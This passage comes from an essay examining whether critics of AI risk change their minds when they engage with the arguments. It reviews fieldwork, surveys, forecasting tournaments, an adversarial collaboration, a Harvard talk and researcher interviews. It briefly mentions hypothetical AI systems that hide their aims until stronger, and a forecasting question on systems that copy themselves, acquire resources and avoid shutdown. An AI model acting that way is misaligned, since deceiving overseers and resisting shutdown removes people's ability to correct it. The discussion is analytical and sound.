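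Collins did thirty years of fieldwork among physicists without becoming one. He built no detectors, and his post and professional reputation remained in sociology. But the physicists let him attend their meetings and talked to him for decades, which gave him something like a regular place among them, so one could fairly call him an unusual kind of insider. He is also an imperfect model for a critic of AI risk. He studied how physicists settled their disputes, including the one over Joseph Weber's early claims to have detected gravitational waves, which most of them rejected. He never set out to deny that the waves exist, so becoming fluent in the physicists' language did little to challenge his own beliefs.

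The colour-blindness result suggests a difficulty for critics of AI risk. If fluency comes from conversation, a critic who only reads books and papers may end up like someone without perfect pitch, who knows what it is but can't pass as having it. Insiders will tell him that he doesn't understand, and they may be right about the language. To become more fluent he has to spend time with them, which is also how he would make friends and hear about jobs. Collins had a salaried post elsewhere while he did this, but most critics would have to do it in their spare time or find someone in the field to pay them.

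### How many stay, and who was there to begin with

Neither Luhrmann nor Collins can say what share of people who learn a group's language go on to join it. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, came close to answering this for the Unification Church, whose members the press called "Moonies". In the 1970s many people believed that the Church brainwashed recruits at its residential workshops. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Barker tracked what happened to the people who attended them.

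Just over 1,000 people went to a Unification Church workshop in the London area in 1979. About 10% joined as full-time members for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still full-time members two years later. Barker also compared joiners with people who attended but did not join. She found that the people who seemed most suggestible were not the ones who stayed, which is evidence against the idea that the Church simply overpowered the weak.

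These figures rule out irresistible absorption, but not a weaker form. Days of lectures, songs and attentive company may have persuaded some people to join who would otherwise have gone home. The 10% rate can't show how many, because there was no randomly assigned comparison group. Barker also counted only people who moved in, and some of the others may have left with a higher opinion of the doctrine. She herself did not join, though she spent years among members and attended conferences at the Church's expense, for which critics attacked her.

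Becoming a full-time Moonie also meant giving up a job and a home, far more than the AI safety community asks of anyone. Someone who finishes an online course on AI risk can join a discussion group and keep both, so a larger share might join in that looser sense. Barker's method is more applicable here than her rates, because she counted everyone who walked in, including those who didn't join. Someone who visited a centre in 1981 would have met only committed members and could have concluded that the lectures were overwhelmingly persuasive.

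It is also hard to tell persuasion from selection among philosophers of religion, who assess arguments for a living. For *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014), David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophy teachers at leading departments. About 73% accepted or leaned towards atheism and about 15% theism, but among specialists in the philosophy of religion, about 72% accepted or leaned towards theism. Studying the arguments for God may have persuaded the specialists, or the field may attract mostly people who already believe in him.

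If nobody ever changed their mind, that selection would have to make theists about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in religion. A ratio that large is plausible, because few atheists want to spend a career studying doctrines such as the Trinity.

For *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018), the philosopher Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion how they had come to their views. Many said that their faith came before their philosophy, and often that they had wanted to understand it better. Some had changed their minds because of their work, but if anything they seem to have moved away from theism more often than towards it. This suggests that theists are a large majority in the field because of who enters it, not because of what they learn there. An earlier survey by De Cruz and Johan De Smedt, *How Do Philosophers Evaluate Natural Theological Arguments?*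 (2016), found that theists rated arguments for God as stronger than atheists did and arguments against God as weaker.

Her respondents were volunteers who looked back on their own lives, and the sample may be missing people who lost their faith and then left for another branch of philosophy. If so, the drift away from theism is larger than it looks. For AI risk, this suggests only that most specialists can be believers even if the arguments, on balance, push them slightly towards doubt.

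### Studying AI risk while afraid of one answer

In 2022, a data scientist in Finland wrote an unusually detailed account of trying to make up her mind about AI risk. She had a master's degree in computer science, and in 2018 she had started working as an AI developer and joined a local effective altruism group. She belonged to the wider movement before she studied the question and later helped run its Finnish branch, so she was never fully an outside critic. But she did not work in AI safety and was not convinced.

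For several years she avoided forming an opinion. At first she worried about the misuse of AI instead. Later she told herself that she knew too little, then that she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem anyway. She also decided that "AI" was one name for two subjects, an idea that would have interested Kuhn. At her office the word meant statistical models that needed suitable data and were useful for a limited range of tasks, while people in effective altruism used it for something powerful and dangerous that was limited only by computing power. Treating these as separate subjects excused her from having a view about the second. She gave up the idea when she saw an advertisement for an AI safety training camp that taught the same software skills she used every day.

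In 2021 she read all of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and took the risk less seriously afterward. She found it hard to trust the parts that seemed more sensible because of a passage about learning good values from AIs that aliens might have built elsewhere in a multiverse. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* was more convincing and persuaded her that people could approach the problem in a meaningful way. She still thought it was a long way from any method she knew. She then took an introductory course on AI safety with other newcomers.

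During the course she noticed that she had begun to take part as a different person, in what she called a "me but AI safety compatible" mode. She used the right slang, referred to things she had read, compared machine learning with animal learning without hesitation, and spoke of AI safety as something "we" should work on. After meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed anything. She could not access her own intuitions in this mode, so discussing her views changed only the ones she held while performing.

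This student's case differs from anything in Kuhn or Luhrmann. She could speak the language but had not slipped into it. Luhrmann's magicians changed without noticing, but this student was aware every day that she had not changed, and she hid it. Other members would probably have thought she was becoming a convert. If a survey had asked her for a probability during one of those meetings, she might have answered as the person she was pretending to be.

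Her motives conflicted. If she concluded that AI risk was crucial, most of the people who had taught her about AI would be wrong, and friends outside the movement might not take her seriously. She thought she could live with that, and would probably change jobs. The opposite conclusion frightened her more. It would mean that a movement she admired for its use of reason and evidence had made an enormous mistake, and she might feel she had to leave. She wrote that she would be better off emotionally if she could press a button and be convinced.

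She asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she decided that the risk was unimportant and stopped looking into it. In a conversation that lasted several hours, they said yes, unless she started actively working against AI safety. The threat of losing them turned out to be mostly imaginary, and she decided that the pressure to have a coherent opinion came from her own expectations. A person can apparently feel strong pressure to share a group's belief even when hardly anyone in the group is applying it. Her friends' exception would still matter to a critic who intended to publish.

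Despite strong motives to believe and two years of reading, she stayed undecided. The reading had taught her to explain what was wrong with a reassuring passage in her own university's online course. The passage assumed that a superintelligent system told to make paperclips would realise that nobody wanted the whole planet turned into a factory. She could now answer that a system might well realise this and still not care. She accepted the replies to the claim that safety would be easy, but remained unsure how much the risk mattered.

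She also came across filtering while looking for something else. When she asked her friends what they had read before they were convinced, they most often said they had started reading because they had always found the subject important. Three people on the course who already had a background in machine learning instead named *Superintelligence*, the book that had put her off, as a deep influence. A friend who did research on algorithms read the same two books. He thought Bostrom's was a bit nuts and Russell was clearly no madman, and he decided to stay out of it all because it was too weird. He wrote no essay, so we know about him only because she mentioned him.

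### Where AI risk differs

Magicians could read almost any event as a success, and theism makes few dated predictions. Much of the case for AI risk is easier to test, because it includes claims about what AI systems will be able to do, roughly when, and how they will misbehave when their training rewards the wrong thing. Kuhn thought that an uncommitted observer could usually tell a later scientific theory from an earlier one by its more accurate predictions, especially numerical ones, and by how many problems it solved. Such an observer could also compare what insiders and critics predicted about AI five years ago with what happened, without joining either group.

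Such a comparison can also correct someone whom no conversation would persuade. In 2022, the Finnish data scientist was fairly sure that deep learning alone would not lead to AI with general human-level ability. Systems built mainly by deep learning have since become far more capable than the ones she worked with. That is a reason for her to be less sure, whatever her friends think, and it would be even if she had never opened either book.

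But the central claim, about catastrophe, is much harder to test. Nobody would be left to record a full confirmation, and every year without a catastrophe is compatible with one later on. People can test only the steps before it, and drift can affect how they read the results. An insider may take a system's misbehaviour as a warning, and its good behaviour as a sign that it might be hiding its aims until it is stronger. Both readings could be correct, but if she would have treated either outcome as support, she is in the position of the magician with the burst pipe. A sceptic who treats each new failure as an ordinary bug, and each new ability as a trick that needs no explanation, has the same problem.

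People on either side can protect themselves by writing down beforehand which result would count against them. The gravitational-wave physicists had to do something similar before anyone would believe them. They agreed in advance what a signal should look like and how unlikely it had to be that noise had produced it, and in 2016 they announced a signal that met the standard. Although Collins could talk about the detectors as well as the physicists could, settling the question took data from the detectors.

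## Experiments in which people were asked to engage

Trammell predicted that most people would stay unconvinced even if they heard every argument. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice come close to testing this by bringing together people who disagreed about AI risk and giving them reasons to keep talking.

### A tournament with rewards for persuasion

The first such experiment was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. They answered 172 questions, ranging from AI test scores in the next few years to human extinction by 2100. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing, and could earn money by persuading others.

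The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The gap remained after four months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

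Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier to do unchallenged when nobody can check the forecast for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. Someone whose friends and colleagues all work on AI risk could easily overestimate other people's worry.

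Several participants gave simpler explanations in the comments under the announcement. One had waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the question by the time it came. His teammates were mostly anonymous usernames, and he never felt connected to them. Another had changed his mind through good conversations elsewhere, but never in a comment thread, and he wished throughout the tournament for video calls. A reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also started closer to the AI safety community. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

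The blogger Scott Alexander made the objection that mattered most for the institute's next study. He suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other topics, was too little for even a clever person to absorb them.

### Eight weeks of paid argument

The institute designed its second study partly to answer that objection. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would settle their disagreement. It ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023 and dealt only with AI.

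The study had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% during the tournament, and their written reasoning had impressed the researchers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. To find them, the researchers started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely. They expected everyone in this group to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

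The sceptics began by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, and other material that its staff recommended. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. They tried to summarise each other's views and then looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators joined most of these hour-long calls, about 35 of them. The rest of the discussion was on a private forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when it became combative. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

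The institute asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to ten. Some kept working unpaid. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and everyone spent roughly 25 or more. Most outside critics spend far less time on the subject, and the pay gave unconvinced participants a reason to stay.

Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that, for a million years, kept either the population below one million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year. The definition excluded a future in which machines took control but left most people alive, although the usual definition of AI risk includes it.

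| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics before | Sceptics after | Concerned before | Concerned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The two groups' medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean fell, so whether the sceptics became more worried depends on which average is used. By the end, the most worried sceptic was less worried than the least worried member of the other group.

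### Who moved, and why

Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another sceptic's forecast rose only because he corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts, five kept them the same and nobody raised them.

Six concerned participants became less worried, but the reasons they gave mostly don't suggest that the sceptics persuaded them. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and three of the six said they were less worried because politicians and newspapers were starting to take AI risk seriously. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown seemed more likely now that so many leading figures had signed a public warning. A fourth moved some of his probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, so he may have been just as pessimistic as before. A fifth had learned more about how often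 other species died out after humans appeared. The sixth gave no reason.

Only the fifth person's reason seems to have come from argument between the two sides. The concerned group often compared AI to the arrival of humans, which was bad for many large animals, and the strength of that comparison depends on how many species actually disappeared. The other stated reasons fit the outside-events explanation much better. The events that alarmed the public in the spring of 2023 made these insiders more hopeful, because they had expected society to pay less attention.

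Such small changes are not unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and around 41% gave answers classed as complicated, often because each theory had changed a bit. Some of those scholars had results from experiments they had run together. The participants in the AI study could not run comparable experiments because they were arguing about what would happen over the rest of the century.

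There is also a mathematical reason to expect people who start so low to move little. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently believe she has more than a one in ten chance of later raising her forecast to 1%, because then her forecast should already be above 0.1%. Judging by their own forecasts, at most about one of eleven such sceptics should have ended up ten times more worried. But Alexander objected that they might be wrong about this because they had not yet heard the arguments. If that had been the main problem, and the arguments were as strong as the concerned group thought, several of the sceptics should have raised their forecasts a lot, but none finished above 2%.

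The study included only 11 sceptics, so it could have missed a low conversion rate. If one in five people like them would come to accept the case after two months of intensive argument, a group of 11 would still contain no converts about 9% of the time. If half would, the chance of seeing none would be about one in 2,000. The study is therefore strong evidence that such argument doesn't convert most people of this kind, but weaker evidence that it converts almost none.

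### Whether each side understood the other

An unconvinced reader may have misunderstood the arguments. At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared how each group described its own case with how the other group described it.

Each side described the other's arguments much as the other side did. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing every human is very hard, that the case relied on theory without real examples, and that people would probably solve the control problem as they went along. The concerned participants listed much the same points when they wrote on the sceptics' behalf. The sceptics, in turn, could explain that progress had been faster than predicted, that nobody knew how to align powerful systems, that such systems might seek power whatever their goals,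 and that competition could make companies careless. One sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, added that his own side had been smug and had offered no convincing reply on instrumental convergence.

The sceptics' summary of the concerned case left out that group's first argument, which was that survival would also require many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study noticed the omission. It matters because much of the disagreement is about whether disaster or survival requires the long chain of events. The sceptics multiplied the probabilities of several steps to disaster and got a very small number. The concerned group started from the assumption that a more capable species usually displaces a weaker one, and asked what would have to happen to prevent that. Sceptics who can recite the concerned group's premises may therefore still,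 in that group's view, be reasoning from the wrong starting point.

The sceptics also gave more weight than the concerned group did to caution, the idea that a very dangerous possibility deserves attention even if it is unlikely. They may have found this the easiest argument for concern about AI to accept, since it let them keep their probability estimates.

The researchers judged for themselves how well the summaries matched. They did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group overall and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were not. The study comes close to showing that several of the sceptics were informed outsiders, but it doesn't record whether the insiders thought each summary was accurate. Kuhn would probably have called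 the sceptics' understanding "translation", and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there could be a deeper kind that takes longer to reach.

### What the sceptics did expect from AI

Few of the sceptics thought AI was mostly hype. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, compared with 88% for the concerned group. One sceptic described a 1% risk of catastrophe as high, and another objected to being called a sceptic because he thought of himself as concerned too.

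The disagreement shrank when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters, including the loss of half the human population through misuse or misalignment, and a collapse in life satisfaction. The median sceptic put a 30% chance on at least one of them happening within a thousand years, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. The groups disagreed about the timing, with the concerned group placing 35 of its 40 percentage points before 2100 and the sceptics placing most of theirs after 2200. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, although three of them answered "never".

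The sceptics expected the last few tasks to take a long time, as they have with self-driving cars. They also thought that gaining real power would require robots as well as intelligence. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, while the other group gave 4%. Someone who accepts most of the case for AI risk but expects everything to take centuries will look unpersuaded if the question only covers the years up to 2100.

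Even so, differing definitions did not fully explain the gap between forecasts for the period before 2100. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which would leave billions alive, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

### What would change their minds

The participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour each on four.

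One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%. Yet for a typical pair, one from each side, learning the answer would be expected to shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

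This crux also showed that the two groups counted different things as evidence. The sceptics said that theoretical arguments with several steps had a poor record of predicting the future, but that they would respond to a real system doing something dangerous. If they described their thinking accurately, another 80 hours of reading would have done little, because it would have given them more of the kind of argument they already distrusted. Only a demonstration was likely to change their minds, and AI companies and testers were better placed than essayists to provide one.

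A commenter on the institute's summary suspected the concerned group of special pleading. If its members trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, they may just be attached to the conclusion. Another commenter replied that people who expect a break with history have to argue from theory, because by definition the historical record doesn't support their prediction. Both points seem fair, and the study can't show which explanation is right because it covered only one topic.

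The finding most relevant to absorption is that, for both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would be a sign of surprising new evidence, but they could not rule out simple deference. The difference matters for a sceptic who moves to San Francisco and makes new friends there, because her "peers" will become more worried without anyone having learned anything new.

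### How the forecasts have held up

If nobody changed their mind, it would help to know which group had been right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the two groups on the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025.

On AI both groups had been too cautious, and the superforecasters more so.

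| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasts of the Olympiad result were the clearest failure, with the superforecasters expecting it in 2035 and the experts in 2030. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should have trusted the experts almost four times as much after that result alone.

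Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and both groups were far too optimistic about technologies such as green hydrogen. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-range estimates of extinction risk.

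These scores are therefore only limited evidence against the sceptics. A commenter on the institute's summary of the 2023 study had argued that if a long argument fails to move clever people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough. He added that superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, while AI safety researchers had careers and a sense of mission at stake. The scores weaken his first point, because good records in geopolitics did not carry over to AI benchmarks. They don't show that the sceptics were wrong about catastrophe, since someone can underestimate how fast AI learns mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

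They also can't show whether the sceptics have become more worried, because the institute was scoring forecasts from 2022. People who said they would respond to real demonstrations have since had three years of them, so a new forecast from the same 11 sceptics would be more informative than further debates. Many of the remaining questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

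### An hour at Harvard

A much shorter experiment seems to give the opposite result. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for the next 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at understanding what people want. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

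*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys of the audience taken before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%.

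That jump makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer twice. Of the rest, 29 went up and six went down. The more someone already knew about the subject, the less likely they were to go up:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
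| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

The remaining attendee had heard nothing about the subject before, and their estimate also rose. The groups started with similar estimates, so the estimates of the well-informed had as much room to rise as those of the newcomers. However, the 60% of near-newcomers who became more worried were nine people, and the apparent reversal among experts is based on two people.

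Soares co-wrote the paper, which measures his own persuasiveness, and Kestin was the moderator. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and the paper itself describes most of the study's weaknesses. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him, even on an anonymous form. Attendees rated their own familiarity only after the talk, which might have changed how much they thought they had known. They had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and half of them put the risk at around 50% or more before anyone spoke. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, the median was 5%.

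The newcomers became more confident as well as more worried. On a five-point scale, confidence rose by 0.8 among those who had known a little and by 0.3 in the whole audience. Given Fantl's view of what novices can learn from an argument they can't fault, their confidence should have risen less than other people's. Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. It may be, but confidence would rise in the same way whether the argument was sound or just well delivered.

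Nobody questioned the audience again a month later, so the survey doesn't measure how long the effect lasted. A listener who left at 70% may have dropped back to 50% the next day after talking to a dismissive colleague.

### Conversations with AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, presented some arguments for worrying about advanced AI, and discussed their objections. Most of the researchers had not sought out the subject, as the invitation described a paid study of how productive researchers saw AI and its future, and did not mention AI safety. Few people responded, and Gates thought this had skewed the sample towards friendly people.

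Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of them and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates's later analysis, reports that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. It also reports that during the interviews, 24 of the 58 people with a recorded answer said they had changed their mind about something, 22 said they had not, and 12 were unclear. Those who said they had changed their mind were much more likely to report a lasting effect, which suggests that the later answers were not just politeness.

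These researchers were better placed than a Harvard audience to judge the technical claims, and they had not already shown an interest in the subject by buying a book about the end of the world. The follow-up also came before the release of ChatGPT, so the later surge of public interest cannot explain their answers. If half of a fairly random group of AI researchers really do think differently for months after an hour's conversation, then many people outside the community can change their minds and do not yet know the arguments well.

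But "a lasting effect on beliefs" is vague about which belief changed, by how much and even in which direction. A researcher who had never thought about instrumental convergence and now had a good reason to reject it could truthfully answer yes. The figure of 24 out of 58 is probably too high, because Gates did not ask everyone every question and was more likely to skip some when the interviewee seemed unsympathetic. The person who had made the case also sent the follow-up, which may have encouraged kind answers.

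Oddly, none of the people who took a new action at work had said in the interview that they would be interested in alignment research, so stated interest was a poor guide to what people did next. The analysis also found that people who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments, while the interview may have had a larger lasting effect on those new to it. Gates was unsure about the larger effect on newcomers, though it matches the pattern at Harvard.

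### Why newcomers moved and committed sceptics did not

An hour was enough to move newcomers, while 80 hours barely moved committed sceptics. Part of this contrast comes from measuring belief in percentage points. A newcomer who goes from 50% to 62%, about the average change among those at Harvard who knew a little, has gone from even odds to odds of about 1.6 to 1. An equally strong argument would move someone who started at 0.10% to only 0.16%. That is a much smaller change in percentage points, but she would have responded just as much.

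The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, a little over a third of that change. The sceptics did move less, but the difference is much smaller than it looks from the percentages. At Harvard they would all have ticked "under 5%" both times. The median sceptic's odds would have had to rise more than 50-fold to leave that category.

Very small probabilities are also hard to measure. A reader of the tournament announcement pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee expected the effect to be weaker among forecasters, who are used to thinking about probability. Still, if the format of a question can change answers that much, a shift from 0.10% to 0.12% may only reflect a change in how someone rounds.

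Prior exposure to the arguments can explain the rest of the contrast. People hear most of the arguments that are new to them in their first hour on a subject, and few in their 80th. The sceptics had already spent four months in a tournament on existential risk, so they had probably heard much of what might have moved them before the study began. At Harvard, people who knew a great deal changed their views much less than those who knew a little, even though many of the more knowledgeable group were already worried. Familiarity seems to make people on either side change their minds less readily. The concerned participants in the 2023 study were at least as hard to persuade by argument as the sceptics, and most of the change in their views came from the news.

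This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the persuasion explanation, in which more engagement steadily produces more belief. It fits better with the idea that arguments change people's minds mostly early on, and that their views then settle. It doesn't show that the views they settle on are true. Alexander was convinced by Velikovsky and then by the rebuttal, and a newcomer at Harvard may have been convinced by the first arguments without yet hearing the replies. The sceptics had heard both sides at length, which may leave a person either wiser or merely entrenched.

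These studies support the filtering explanation fairly well. Sceptics who were paid to stay in the discussion to the end remained sceptics, as Trammell would have predicted. But he was talking about people picked at random, and Gates's interviews came closer to that than the institute's study did. The interviews suggest that many people who would never have sought out the arguments see some merit in them, at least in the first round.

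### What the designs leave out

Choosing people because they firmly disagree helps researchers study the disagreement, but it makes it harder to learn how often engagement ends one. The sceptics had to have forecast below 1% and defended the forecast well in writing. The 1% limit was not very demanding, because the median superforecaster in the tournament put extinction at 0.38%. But the sceptics the institute chose had a median of 0.10% for a slightly broader kind of catastrophe, so they were probably more sceptical than superforecasters in general. The institute did not invite people who were at 2% and wavering, whom a good conversation might have swayed either way.

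Leaving out people who have already been persuaded could considerably lower the measured rate of persuasion. Suppose that of 100 doubters, half are open to persuasion and half will never change their minds. A first round of argument converts 25 of the open ones. If a researcher then recruits from the remaining 75, only 25 of them are open, and an equally effective second round will convert 12 or 13, or about 17% instead of 25%. The rate could fall much further if she also picks those with the best-defended positions. The concerned group went through a similar selection, since its members had to be good advocates for their view.

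None of the studies had a control group, unlike the randomised reading test in Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. This matters most for results from the spring of 2023, when many people were changing their minds about AI. Without a control group, nobody can rule out that sceptics who did not take part became more worried than those who did, which would mean the arguments left participants less worried than they would otherwise have been.

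The experiments' largest omission is the social and financial ties that absorption depends on, and the time it takes. The participants met on video calls about once a fortnight, argued on a forum for hourly pay, and kept their own friends and jobs. None of them stood to gain financially from becoming more worried. No one joined a shared office or began a relationship with an alignment researcher, and the Harvard audience met for only one evening. The Finnish data scientist had spent years among people who cared about AI risk before she noticed herself talking like one of them. Two months of scheduled disagreement offers little chance for that to happen, particularly when the organisers have assigned each person to a named side. One participant in the tournament thought that strong team identities had made both groups more stubborn.

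The institute asks whether participants would have converged more if they had spent longer on the project and met in person. It also suggests that personality may explain some of the gap. The sceptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines, which suggests they were more conscientious, while early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. If temperament determines who finds the case plausible, it probably also affects who enjoys the forums and who applies for the jobs, and a study that measures only hours of argument will not detect that influence.

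A training programme with more good applicants than places could test directly whether immersion among insiders changes people's beliefs, by choosing at random among applicants it rates about equally. Both groups would start with similar beliefs and read the same news, but only those admitted would spend months living and working among insiders. Comparing the groups' forecasts a year later would show the effect of immersion. Most applicants already accept the case for AI risk, however, so the experiment would show much more about how belief deepens than about how critics come to believe. Testing the effect on critics would require offering places on the same terms to people who think the whole field is mistaken, and enough of them would have to accept.

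## Surveys of whether people who know the arguments worry more

Experiments can record how people's views change, but they are expensive and reach few people. Surveys can measure how much thousands of researchers know about AI risk and how worried they are. Most of the few surveys that have compared the two found that people who know more worry somewhat more. This may be because the arguments persuade people, or because people who were already worried are more likely to read them.

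### Vocabulary and worry among AI experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field e-mailed 1,090 people who worked in machine learning or studied it. About 10% replied, for a sample of 111. He took most of the names from the author lists of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and added about 100 doctoral students and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. He also wrote to AI safety researchers from the Cambridge summer fellowship that funded the study, where he was a fellow.

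Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from standard machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety concepts included instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power, and scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems that have become more capable than their supervisors. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. For scalable oversight, the figures were 58% and 23%. The abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence doesn't match the paper's own table.

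People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

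However, his questions measured whether people knew the names of ideas, and someone can accept an idea without knowing its name. About 51% of the sample agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them did not know the term. 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% called those risks overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. For example, a researcher who puts the risk at 2% could think it deserves concern and still consider an estimate of 99% overstated.

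### The result without the safety researchers

About 9% of those who stated their job were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship. They averaged 1.57 out of 5 on "risks are overstated", while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. They also knew the safety terms much better than the others. A small group that is extreme on both measures can create a correlation in the whole sample even if the two are unrelated among everyone else.

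Field doesn't report the correlation without the safety researchers, but his published figures allow a rough estimate. Their averages are consistent with a group of only seven. If all seven knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, excluding them would weaken the correlation from −0.23 to about −0.1 among the remaining 104 people. In a sample of that size, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 could plausibly be due to chance.

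The result for the off switch is a little more robust. About 26 people knew the term "scalable oversight", and only four of them thought we could always switch AI off. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29 on that statement, so none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven were among the 26, then four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%, still well below the 41% among people who did not know the term. But a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Field could also compare four safety terms with several beliefs, which made it more likely that a striking result would appear by chance.

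The link between knowledge and worry may therefore be weak or absent among experts outside the AI safety community, the group relevant to whether critics change their minds. The sample is too small to settle this. One self-rated question about one term is also a crude measure of knowledge, and crude measures tend to hide real relationships.

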